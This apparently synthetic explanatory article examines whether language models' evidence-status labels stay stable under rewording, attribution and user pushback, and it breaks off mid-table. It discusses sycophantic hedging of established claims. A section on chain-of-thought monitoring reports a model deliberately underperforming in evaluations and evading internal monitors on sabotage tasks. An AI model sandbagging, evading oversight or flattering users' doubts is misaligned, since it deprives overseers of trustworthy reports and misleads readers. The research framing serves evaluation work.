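# Do a language model's "established" and "speculative" labels hold under rewording and pushback?

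## What does it mean to call a claim established or speculative?

People increasingly use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise and write research. The models often describe claims as "well established", "contested" or "speculative". These descriptions are status labels, which state how strong the evidence for a claim is. Readers without time to check the evidence rely on the label instead. Its usefulness to them depends on whether the model would have given the same label if somebody had phrased the question differently, credited the claim to another author or objected to the first answer.

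Scientific bodies labelled claims long before language models existed, and some have written down what each level requires. The Fifth National Climate Assessment, the US government's main report on climate change, gives most of its key conclusions one of four confidence levels. *Front matter* (Avery, Crimmins and colleagues, 2023), the assessment's guide for readers, lists the criteria.

| Confidence level | Strength of evidence | Degree of agreement |
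|---|---|---|
| Very high | Strong: established theory, multiple sources, accepted methods | High consensus |
| High | Moderate: several sources, some consistency, varying methods or thin documentation | Medium consensus |
| Medium | Suggestive: few sources, limited consistency, methods still emerging | Competing schools of thought |
| Low | Inconclusive: limited sources, extrapolation, inconsistent findings, untested methods | Disagreement, or no expert opinion to speak of |

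Everyday labels fit this scale only roughly. "Established" belongs near the top and "speculative" at the bottom. "Contested" fits best at medium, which includes competing schools, but the low row also includes disagreement among experts. The scale combines agreement and evidence in a single ranking, whereas "contested" is mainly about agreement and "speculative" is mainly about evidence.

The assessment took its terms from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, but the IPCC's own scheme keeps evidence and agreement separate for longer. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask authors to first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. The authors then choose one of five confidence levels, from very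 low to very high, and experts who start from the same two ratings may still choose different levels. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors report the two ratings without a confidence level.

High-temperature superconductivity shows why it is useful to separate contested claims from speculative ones. Certain materials conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures too high for the conventional theory to explain, and physicists have argued for decades about the reason. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) gathered about 180,000 publications on superconductivity, took the most cited tenth from each year and sorted them by nine candidate mechanisms. They attribute the lack of consensus to claims being scattered and often indirect, rather than to a shortage of data. The mechanism is therefore contested in the full sense, and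 calling the whole question speculative would mislead a reader.

Medicine has a comparable scale called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 100 organisations use, the World Health Organization among them. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, describe how it works. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" certainty and evidence from other studies usually starts at "low". Reviewers then move the rating down, normally one level at a time, for any of five faults:

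- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- inconsistency between the studies' results
- indirectness, where the studies answer a slightly different question
- imprecision, where the range of plausible effects is wide
- publication bias, where unwelcome results stay in the drawer

The possible outcomes are high, moderate, low and very low. A few things, such as a very large effect, can move a rating up.

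One of their worked examples concerns compression stockings on flights of more than six hours. In nine studies with 2,637 participants, the estimated risk of symptomless deep vein thrombosis (an unnoticed blood clot in a deep vein) with stockings was about a tenth of the risk without them, and the rating is high. For clots in veins near the surface, the best estimate is that stockings reduce the risk to a little under half, but the range of plausible effects includes no difference, and the rating is moderate. The rating for swelling is low.

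### Truth, sureness and wording

A low label describes how well the studies support a claim, so a claim can deserve one and still be true. In the swelling result, travellers with stockings scored on average 4.7 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10 than travellers without them. That difference is large and may well be real, but the rating is low because nobody had validated the scale, and whoever scored the swelling could know who had worn stockings. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about superconductors, where a mechanism with fewer papers behind it has weaker support in the literature but is not wrong for that reason.

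A label also differs from how sure the model is. Researchers often ask a model to report its certainty in words or numbers, which is called its stated confidence. A model could be 99% sure, and right, that the mechanism of high-temperature superconductivity is contested. The word "confidence" can be confusing here because the climate bodies use it for the standing of the evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading their confidence levels as probabilities, and they use a separate scale for probability, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. They also forbid authors to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know. An even chance can rest on excellent evidence, as it does for a fair coin landing heads.

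Status labels and stated confidence are also produced differently. *Calibrated Language*, by Scheetz, Avery and Crimmins, describes how the climate assessment's chapter authors survey the literature and agree on a confidence level as a group. A model that reports being 90% sure has answered a question about itself. Many experiments on language models record stated confidence, or only whether an answer changed, so applying their results to status labels takes some care.

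The firmness of a sentence is even easier to mistake for a label, because in good practice the wording follows the rating. In another example from Schünemann and colleagues, on giving probiotics to children who are taking antibiotics, the evidence for under-fives is of moderate certainty and the table reads "probably decreases" diarrhoea. For older children the certainty is low and the verb becomes "may decrease". The reviewers decided the rating first and chose the verb to match. A reader of a chatbot's answer can't assume the same, because a "may" there could reflect weak evidence or a habit of style.

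The absence of a qualifier can also signal how settled a claim is. Avery and colleagues explain that when a key message in the climate assessment has no confidence or likelihood term, it is meant as a statement of fact. A model can therefore raise a claim's standing by dropping a qualifier, or lower it by adding "some researchers believe", without using a word like "established".

### One claim, three changes

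If a status label describes the evidence for a claim, it should depend only on the claim and the evidence. The label should stay the same if the wording, the author or the listener changes but the evidence does not. The experiments on label stability test this principle of invariance, directly or indirectly.

A model's neutral label is its answer when someone asks how well established a claim is without giving an opinion, naming an author or raising an objection. For the claim that wearing compression stockings on a flight of more than six hours lowers the risk of symptomless deep vein thrombosis, we can compare the neutral label with a reference label, the "high" that the GRADE reviewers gave.

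A rewording changes a claim's phrasing but not what it asserts, so the label should stay the same. An example is "On flights of over six hours, passengers in compression stockings are less likely to develop symptomless clots in the deep veins." Rewording requires care, because leaving out "symptomless" would make the claim broader and change the evidence behind it. None of the 2,821 participants in the studies developed a deep clot with symptoms, so the studies provide no estimate of the effect of stockings on such clots. A more cautious label for the broader claim would therefore reflect a real difference in the evidence.

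Rewording a claim can change how people judge it even when the facts stay the same. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite the finding that people judge a 10% chance of dying more harshly than a 90% chance of surviving, and they suggest that authors report both. A model trained on human writing might react the same way, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

An attribution says who made a claim, but it doesn't change the evidence for it. The evidence is the same nine studies whether the sentence begins "according to a company that sells compression stockings" or "according to a professor of vascular medicine". A reader may reasonably trust a professor over a salesman when their word is all there is to go on, but here the reader also has the studies.

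Pushback comes after the model has labeled a claim, as when it answers "established" and the user replies, "I don't think that's settled." If the model then changes its label to "contested", it does so without new evidence. If the user had described a large new trial that found no benefit, the model would have had new evidence to consider.

Committees of experts face similar pressure. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view once somebody has expressed it and then become overconfident in it, and that estimates stay too close to earlier versions. They suggest that each author write down a private assessment before the discussion starts. A neutral label serves much the same purpose for a model, since it records the model's assessment before anyone has pressured it.

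### Sycophancy

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model shifts towards a user's view for reasons other than evidence. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when it ought to correct, qualify or resist it. Agreeing with a user who is right therefore doesn't count. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) had users dispute the climate assessment's confidence levels. It defines sycophancy more narrowly, as a shift under pressure towards the wrong label that the user has named.

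Both definitions require knowing which label was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore classify each user's claim before judging the model's reply. They distinguish "contested" claims, which have substantial evidence or expert opinion on both sides, from "unsupported" ones, which lack adequate evidence. They also recognise the opposite mistake to sycophancy, strongly challenging a valid claim. A model that never changed its position would avoid sycophancy but often make this other mistake.

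Sycophancy about a claim's status can be hard to spot because it need not involve a false statement about the subject itself. One key message of the climate assessment has the heading "Human Activities Have Caused the Observed Global Warming". A user might mention that he has never quite believed this and then ask for a paragraph on the subject for a newsletter. If the model writes that temperatures have risen, gives the correct figures and adds that the causes are "still debated", it has accommodated his doubt by labelling an established claim as unsettled. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list this sort of implicit agreement through hedging as a form of sycophancy.

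The user knows what he typed, but the newsletter's readers can't tell whether "still debated" came from the literature or from his aside. Expert bodies guard against this by publishing their reasons. Each chapter of the climate assessment ends with "traceable accounts", which set out the evidence behind every key message and how the authors reached their confidence level. GRADE reviewers explain in a footnote or comment why they rated the evidence below "high". A model's summary can label a claim without giving any such explanation.

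Research on AI safety has the same weakness, and a label there may influence whether somebody relies on a safeguard. If a researcher argues with a model for an hour and then pastes its summary into a memo, colleagues will read "speculative" beside a warning, or "established" beside a protective measure, without having seen the argument that led to the label.

### When a label should change

A stable label can still change over time, as a recent case from AI safety shows. Many current models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text reliably reflects the model's thinking, people, or programs working for them, can read it and catch a model that is planning something it should not. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers helped write a mid-2025 paper that described this method as valuable but "fragile". The claim that the written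 reasoning is reliable therefore had serious support but was never established. A fair label at the time would have been near the climate assessment's medium level.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of its model GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and on certain sabotage tasks it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors.

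OpenAI noted that the findings come largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors. It also reported seeing no evidence of reasoning concealed inside innocent-looking text, and finding Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall. These are a company's tests of its own product, and they provide little evidence about whether the written reasoning of older models was misleading. But they bear directly on the claim, at least for the newest models, so the claim should get a lower label after 3 September than before. A model whose training data stop before that date will not have this information, so a user who objects by quoting the overview is giving it evidence.

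Suppose that in August a user had scoffed at the idea of reading a model's mind, without offering evidence, and the model had lowered its label in response. That would have been a mistake, even though new evidence justified the lower label a few weeks later. A label lowered because of pushback looks the same as one lowered because of evidence, so to tell them apart an experimenter has to hold the evidence fixed and change only the wording, the author or the user's reaction.

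## How can the stability of a label be measured?

An experimenter has to define the labels before holding the evidence fixed and changing one thing at a time. If the model has to guess where "established" ends and "contested" begins, some labels will flip because the question is vague. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five language models apply a 21-item checklist of reporting quality to published studies. The models disagreed with human experts most on items that were ambiguous or conditional, and agreement rose after the researchers rewrote those items. Koneru and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their climate test by including the assessment's own criteria for its four confidence levels in the prompt.

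The next step is to choose claims that already have reference labels, ideally spread over the whole scale. Koneru and colleagues took 770 claims from the fourth and fifth US climate assessments. They used a language model to split key messages into single assertions, and an expert among the authors checked each one. The assessments rate 22.3% of these claims "very high", 53.9% "high", 22.1% "medium" and 1.7% (13 claims) "low". Low ratings are rare probably because the people writing a national assessment have little reason to base its key messages on weak findings. We can't learn much about how a model treats speculation from a test with so few weak claims.

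The experimenter then collects the neutral label for each claim several times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different labels (repeat variation). Suppose a model answers "established" 90% of the time and "contested" 10% of the time. Two runs of the same prompt will then differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1, since either run can produce the "contested" label). Somebody who ran each prompt once in its original wording and once reworded would therefore see about 18% of labels change even if the rewording had no effect.

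Most models that researchers run themselves can be set to temperature zero, which removes the random choice. Reruns then usually match, but a model almost evenly split between two labels can still switch after a trivial edit. Koneru and colleagues used this setting and scored each claim only once, so they have no estimate of how much the labels vary between reruns. But they recorded the probability each model gave to each label, which shows how close the decision was.

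The experimenter then introduces the change, which is a rewording, an attribution or some pushback, and also runs a matched control, which is the same test without the change. For a rewording, the control is the original sentence again. For an attribution, it is the same sentence without the name. For pushback, the control needs a second message, such as "Please give your label for this claim again," because the objection also arrives as a second message and gives the model another chance to answer. Without this control, the experimenter would mistake flips caused by asking twice for flips caused by the objection.

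A test can easily change two things at once by accident. When Koneru and colleagues gave a model only the claim, they asked for a rating "based on the scientific consensus". When they added the assessment's evidence, they asked for a rating based only on the context provided. Any difference between the two sets of ratings could come from the added evidence or from the change in the question.

### Equal confidence for equal meaning

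The principle behind such a test has a formal version. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, state it for a model's confidence in its answers, which is not the same as a status label but should obey the same rule. Let $x$ be a question, $y$ an answer and $\hat{c}(x,y)$ the model's confidence that $y$ is correct. If $x'$ is another way of asking the same question, and $y'$ another way of giving the same answer, then

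$$\hat{c}(x,y) = \hat{c}(x',y) \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{c}(x,y) = \hat{c}(x,y').$$

A model's confidence should depend on what a question means, so two phrasings of the same question should get the same confidence. If the confidence changes, the wording caused the change. Likewise, a model should give each status label with the same probability however the claim is worded. Two single runs can still produce different labels by chance without violating this requirement.

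Matta and colleagues tested the rule on Alibaba's open model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, using 1,500 facts in two phrasings each. When the model stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 1, the average gap between phrasings was only 0.025. They do not count this as a success, because the model almost always reported near-certainty, whether it was right or wrong, so the two numbers had little room to differ.

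Matta and colleagues also measured confidence indirectly, by collecting 16 answers to each phrasing and counting how many agreed with one another. The average gap between phrasings on this measure was 0.163. Some of that is surely repeat variation. If a model gives a particular answer half the time, the share of that answer will differ by about 0.14 on average between two batches of 16 answers to the *same* phrasing, and by less if the model is steadier. Matta and colleagues attribute the gap to the separate sampling for each phrasing. A matched control, with one phrasing sampled twice, would have shown how much of the 0.163 was due to the rewording.

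### Scoring one hundred claims

In a hypothetical test, a model labels 100 claims, and a user responds to each label with scepticism but no evidence. The model then labels the claims again.

| Label before pushback | Established after | Contested after | Speculative after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 32 | 14 | 4 | 50 |
| Contested | 2 | 24 | 4 | 30 |
| Speculative | 0 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
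| Total | 34 | 40 | 26 | 100 |

The 74 labels on the diagonal (32 + 24 + 18) stayed the same and the other 26 flipped, for a flip rate of 26%. If 8 labels flip in the matched control, the net effect of the pushback is 26 − 8 = 18 percentage points. This estimate is rough because there are only 100 claims. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval is about 8 to 28 points.

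The flip rate doesn't show which way the labels changed. Here 22 of the 26 flips were towards "speculative" and 4 were towards "established". If the 8 flips in the control were evenly split, the pushback added 18 flips towards "speculative" and none towards "established", which suggests that the model changed its labels to match the user's doubt. An even split of the 26 flips would have given the same flip rate, but would suggest that the objection made the labels less stable without moving them towards the user's view.

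The starting labels also affect these counts. A speculative claim can't fall and an established one can't rise, so in this example 80 claims could fall and only 50 could rise. Of those, 22 (27.5%) fell and 4 (8%) rose. The difference between the percentages is still large, but their ratio is smaller than 22 to 4. In a set made up mostly of established claims, even random label changes would be mostly downward.

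The flip rate also treats a drop from "established" to "speculative" as no worse than a drop to "contested". Weighted kappa corrects for this. It builds on Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two sets of ratings:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of ratings that agree, and $P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often each label occurs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, $P_o$ is 0.74 and $P_e$ is 0.50 × 0.34 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.26 = 0.342, so kappa is 0.60.

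The weighted version counts disagreements by their size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{|i-j|}{K-1}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of claims that moved from label $i$ to label $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share we would expect by chance, and $K$ is the number of labels. With three labels, a one-step move has a weight of one half and a two-step move has a weight of one. The 22 one-step moves and 4 two-step moves give a weighted observed disagreement of 0.15. The disagreement expected by chance is 0.428, so linear weighted kappa is 1 − 0.15/0.428 = 0.65.

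Some researchers square the weights, which penalises long moves more heavily relative to short ones. In the example, this raises the result to 0.70 because most of the flips were short. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* compares models' ratings of the risk of bias in clinical trials with those of human reviewers, and likewise takes a higher kappa with squared weights to suggest that most disagreements were small. For GPT-5's overall ratings, kappa was 0.78 with linear weights and 0.81 with squared ones.

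Kappa has two weaknesses as a measure of stability. First, it doesn't show the direction of change. If we swapped "before" and "after" in the table, so that 22 labels rose and 4 fell, kappa would still be 0.65. Second, it depends on how common each label is, which is why *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reports a second coefficient beside it. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), two older models gave the same rating as a human 79% of the time, but kappas between humans and models ranged only from 0.34 to 0.44. Those numbers imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on more than 60% of the items. Kappa will have the same problem in a test where nearly all the claims deserve the same label.

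### Shifts that don't change the label

A model can move towards a user's view without changing its label. Detecting this requires the probability of each label. Koneru and colleagues scored those probabilities in two ways.

Their first measure, the ranked probability score, compares the probabilities with the reference label:

$$RPS = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(F_k - R_k)^2$$

The labels are ordered from 1 to $K$. $F_k$ is the total probability that the model gives to the first $k$ labels, and $R_k$ is 1 if the reference label is among those $k$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

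Suppose a model gives "established" a probability of 0.7, "contested" 0.2 and "speculative" 0.1. If the reference label is "established", the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.9 − 1)² = 0.10. The score would be 0.50 if the reference were "contested" and 1.30 if it were "speculative", because larger errors on the scale score higher. If pushback then changes the probabilities to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the most likely label is still "established", so the label hasn't flipped, but the score against an "established" reference rises from 0.10 to about 0.33.

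However, the ranked probability score measures accuracy, which can stay constant while the label changes. If the reference is "contested", a model that is certain of "established" scores 1. If it then becomes certain of "speculative", it scores 1 again, although its label has moved from one end of the scale to the other.

The other measure, ordinal variance, describes how widely the model spreads its probability over the scale. If $p_i$ is the probability of label $i$, and $m$ is the average position on the scale, the formula is:

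$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\,(i-m)^2, \qquad m = p_1 + 2p_2 + \dots + Kp_K$$

The measure is 0 when all the probability is on one label. With three labels, it reaches its maximum of 1 when half the probability is on "established" and half is on "speculative". In the example above, pushback raises it from 0.44 to 0.51, so the model's choice of label is slightly less certain.

Ordinal variance doesn't involve the reference label, so it can be low even when the model's labels are mostly wrong. On the four-level climate scale its maximum is 2.25, and Google's Gemma-3-4B stayed between 0.073 and 0.092 throughout. Yet when the model saw only the bare claim and a user said that researchers doubted the expert rating, it concentrated its probability on wrong labels and matched the assessment on 0.0% of claims.

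Some companies don't let outsiders see these probabilities. An experimenter can still estimate them by running each prompt many times and counting how often each label appears, but this costs more.

### Stability without information

A model that calls every claim "established", regardless of wording, author or pushback, is perfectly stable, but its labels are worthless because they don't separate established claims from speculative ones. Its flip rate and repeat variation are both zero. Kappa doesn't help detect the problem, because observed and chance agreement are both 100% and the formula becomes 0/0.

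Matta and colleagues describe the same problem with confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence are right. A model that is right 70% of the time would be calibrated if it reported 70% confidence for every answer, but readers couldn't use those scores to decide which answers to trust.

Something close to this may have happened in the climate test. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest of the 19 models, matched the assessment on 54.2% of claims both with no pressure and when the user cited doubting researchers. A program that always answered "high" would have matched on 415 of the 770 claims, or 53.9%, about two claims fewer than the model. The two scores could be this close by coincidence, but it would be worth counting how often the model gave each label before crediting it with resisting pressure.

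A test of stability must therefore also measure sensitivity, the degree to which labels differ when the evidence behind the claims differs. One way is to compare the neutral labels with the reference labels by weighted kappa, which is 0 for a model that always gives the same label, provided the reference labels vary. Another is to include pairs of claims that sound alike but deserve different labels. For example, "Stockings reduce the risk of symptomless deep clots on long flights" has a high GRADE rating, while "Stockings reduce swelling on long flights" has a low one.

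### How closely experts agree

People assign the reference labels, and they don't always rate the same evidence alike. That limits how closely we can expect a model to match the labels.

The most encouraging figures for GRADE, the medical scale, come from *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013). Ten students and 15 members of the group that developed GRADE rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with the GRADE criteria. With the criteria, reliability for two raters (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. The written criteria made much more difference than expertise did, which is another reason to put them in the model's prompt. Having pairs of raters agree on a joint rating did not improve reliability further.

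These figures probably overstate a single rater's reliability. Reliability rose to between 0.74 and 0.80 with three raters and between 0.79 and 0.84 with four, as one would expect if the figures describe the raters' averaged ratings. If they do, the standard formula for the reliability of averages gives about 0.5 to 0.55 for a single rater, which would be the fairer comparison for one model.

Agreement is lower in working reviews. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had pairs of experienced reviewers apply GRADE to three of their own systematic reviews. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.44 for treatments of bronchiolitis, a lung infection in small children, and 0.18 for pain relief after hip fractures. They could not calculate kappa for shoulder surgery because one reviewer had given every outcome the same rating, so they reported raw agreement, which was 58%.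 Reviewers disagreed partly about the bottom of the scale. Some thought that a single study was enough for "low" and kept "very low" for cases with no evidence.

Agreement also depends on the material. In an early GRADE trial with 17 judges, kappas ranged from 0 to 0.82 depending on the question (*Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*). Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2013), in *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence*, found that experienced reviewers could differ greatly over the same evidence, especially where they could not combine the studies statistically and had to rely on their own judgement. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) found moderate to substantial agreement on evidence that compared several treatments at once, but the work was slow, with median times for one such body of evidence ranging from 160 to 481 minutes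 with GRADE.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for the IPCC's confidence terms. However, changingclimate.ca's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, which adopts the IPCC's scale, calls the boundaries between levels "fuzzy".

So a model that matches expert labels with a kappa of around 0.5 may be doing as well as another trained reviewer would, and a single expert's label is an unreliable standard for any one claim. Agreement between models and reviewers varies even more than agreement between people. GPT-5's 0.78 came from ratings with RoB 2, a standard tool for judging bias in trials. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, four other models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek v3, reached only 0.06 to 0.13 with the same tool. The two results come from different models, trials and human reviewers,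 so neither shows how well models can rate evidence in general.

Flips should be judged by a stricter standard than disagreement between people, because a flip is a change in one model's label when the evidence hasn't changed. A kappa of 0.65 would be respectable between two reviewers, but between a model's labels before and after an objection that adds no evidence, it means that about a quarter of the labels changed. The human figures still help in judging how serious a flip is. Experts often differ by one level, so a one-step flip may reflect a claim that really is on the border, but a drop from "established" to "speculative" is much harder to justify.

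### Hazards of measurement

Even with a matched control, seemingly trivial details can change the result. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) document several in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They asked eight small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families up to 568 trivia questions each, then objected to the answers. They measured whether the models changed their answers, not their status labels, but the same problems apply to both.

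A test that uses only one wording for each type of pushback can mistake the effect of the wording for the effect of the type. In earlier work, Aamir and Bin Adil wrote one sentence for each type of objection, and an emotional objection seemed much more effective than a plain one against Llama-3.2-1B. For every question that flipped only under the plain objection, four flipped only under the emotional one. When they repeated the test with five wordings of each type, 35 questions flipped only under the plain objection and 30 only under the emotional one, so the earlier difference came from the particular sentences they had used. Koneru and colleagues used one fixed template for each type of pressure, so the differences they found between types may also come from the wording.

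Adding more wordings caused a new problem because some of them didn't ask the model to reconsider. Models gave no clear answer in 0.9% of cases with the original sentences, but in 25% to 30% of cases with three of the four new wordings. Many of these replies responded to the framing of the objection. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might explain that it had no friends. Such replies made up 50% to 99% of the apparent withdrawals, depending on the model.

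How the experimenter counts withdrawals can reverse a finding. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the plain objection produced more flips than the emotional one when Aamir and Bin Adil counted only replies that committed to a wrong answer. When they also counted replies that committed to no answer, the emotional objection produced more, though this second difference could be due to chance. A test of status labels needs a separate category for replies in which the model drops its label or declines to give one.

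Measuring stability also requires judging the replies, which large experiments usually leave to another language model. Aamir and Bin Adil used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. To check it, one of them coded 200 replies without seeing its verdicts.

| Judge's verdict | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Human: withdrawn | Human: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 14 | 63 | 2 | 1 |
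| Withdrawn | 1 | 2 | 26 | 0 |
| Unclear | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The judge and the human coder agreed on 81.0% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.707. The judge marked 14 replies incorrect that the human read as correct, and the reverse happened only 6 times, so the judge's verdicts somewhat overstate how often models gave in. Its "unclear" verdict was the least reliable, since 7 of those 12 replies contained a correct answer. The human coder was also one of the researchers, and a second, independent reader might have disagreed with both the coder and the judge.

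A judge's errors do the most harm when they are more frequent in one condition than another, because they can create a false difference between the conditions. In this sample, the judge and the human disagreed on 30.6% of replies to plain objections but only 11.8% of replies to objections that cited an authority. With 200 replies, that gap could be due to chance, but it is large enough to justify checking each condition separately.

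A control is matched only if it uses the same program and numerical precision as the run it is compared with, because both can change a model's output. Lower precision stores the model's internal numbers less exactly to save memory and time. When Aamir and Bin Adil switched from 32-bit numbers to two common 16-bit formats, 11.6% and 10.4% of the verdicts changed, even though the model and prompts were the same and no words were chosen at random. In another check, Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops on 13% of the test conversations when run with one program and on under 1% with another.

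Status labels are probably harder to judge than trivia answers. Two careful readers might disagree about whether "widely accepted, though researchers still debate the size of the effect" means established or contested. Koneru and colleagues avoided this problem by making the model choose one of four letters. But people mostly see status labels in ordinary prose, and a model that picks the letter for "very high" in a test may still write "some scientists believe" in a summary.

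## Does the label survive a rewording of the claim?

A rewording test can change either the claim itself, such as "Compression stockings reduce swelling on long flights," or the request for a label, which one user might phrase as "How well established is this?" and another as "How strong is the evidence here?" If rewording the claim changes the label, the model has responded to an author's style. Two readers who check the same sentence can get different labels if the label depends on how they phrase the request.

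We have more evidence on whether a model's answers survive rewording than on whether its labels do. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions and tested 34 models on them. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, but their accuracy fell significantly. One possible reason is that the original wordings were in the models' training data. Well-known research claims also circulate in stock phrases, so a model might be more likely to label a claim "established" when the phrasing is familiar. This is a conjecture, since the experiment didn't ask for labels.

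### Steady scores that ignore the answer

A score can survive rewording merely because it hardly depends on what the claim says. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) looks for this problem in confidence estimators, procedures that give a model's answer a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be right. The paper proposes three scores.

Robustness covers changes to the prompt. The experimenter keeps the question, rewords the instruction that comes with it, and checks whether the confidence moves:

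$$\text{P-RB} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Std}\left(\{f(y_i^{(m)},x_i,t_m)\}_{m\in I_i}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the confidence in answer $y$ to question $x$ under instruction $t$, and $N$ is the number of questions. The set $I_i$ contains only the instructions that produced an answer with the same meaning as the default instruction's answer. Std is the standard deviation. A score of 1 means the confidence never changed.

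Stability covers changes to the wording of the answer, which makes it the closest of the three to rewording a claim. The experimenter keeps one instruction, collects several answers to each question and groups them by meaning. If $Y_i^{\max}$ is the largest group, then

$$\text{A-STB} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Std}\left(\{f(y,x_i,t)\}_{y\in Y_i^{\max}}\right)$$

Sensitivity checks whether the confidence differs between answers that mean different things. It compares the largest group with the smallest, $Y_i^{\min}$:

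$$\text{A-SST} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\Delta(Y_i^{\max},Y_i^{\min}) - \Delta(Y_i^{\max},Y_i^{\max})\right|$$

$\Delta(A,B)$ is the average gap in confidence between an answer from group $A$ and an answer from group $B$.

Suppose a model says twice that a musician was born in Dallas, with confidence 0.80 and 0.90, and once that he was born in Houston, with confidence 0.50. The standard deviation of the two Dallas scores is 0.05, so stability is 0.95. The average gap in confidence between the Dallas and Houston answers is 0.35. The average gap within the Dallas group is 0.05, because the formula also compares each answer with itself. Sensitivity is the difference, 0.30. If the Houston answer had received 0.85, sensitivity would have been zero, even though the model had named two different cities.

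None of these scores requires knowing the right answer, so an experimenter could apply them to claims that no expert panel has rated. But sensitivity doesn't measure whether confidence shifts in the right direction, so an estimator that is wrongly more confident in Houston than in Dallas can score as well as one that is correctly more confident in Dallas.

Xia and colleagues used a simulation to show why the usual measures are not enough. They generated 100,000 questions of random difficulty, with ten answers each, and made the answers to harder questions less likely to be right. One estimator based its scores only on the question's difficulty, not on the answer. If the answers to a question were expected to be right 70% of the time, it gave every answer to that question 0.7, including the wrong ones.

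| Estimator | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which answers are right | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Knows only the difficulty | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Guesses 0 or 1 according to difficulty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Always gives 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the Brier score is the average squared error of the confidence. Lower is better for both. AUROC is the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The estimator based only on question difficulty scores well on all three because it separates easy questions from hard ones, but it can't help someone choose between two answers to the same question.

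A labelling model could fail in the same way by calling everything about vaccines "established" and everything about diet "contested". Its labels would stay the same under any rewording, and they would match expert labels fairly often, since some fields are more settled than others.

Real estimators came close to this. Xia and colleagues tested ten methods on 11 models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o families, with 1,000 test questions from each of four factual question sets. They used ten wordings of the instruction to score robustness and ten sampled answers per question for the other two scores. The table gives averages over the models for five of the methods. The first figure in each cell is for SciQ, which has science questions, and the second is for PopQA, which asks about people, places and works.

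| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model how certain it is | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| Ask whether the answer is true and use the probability of "True" | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
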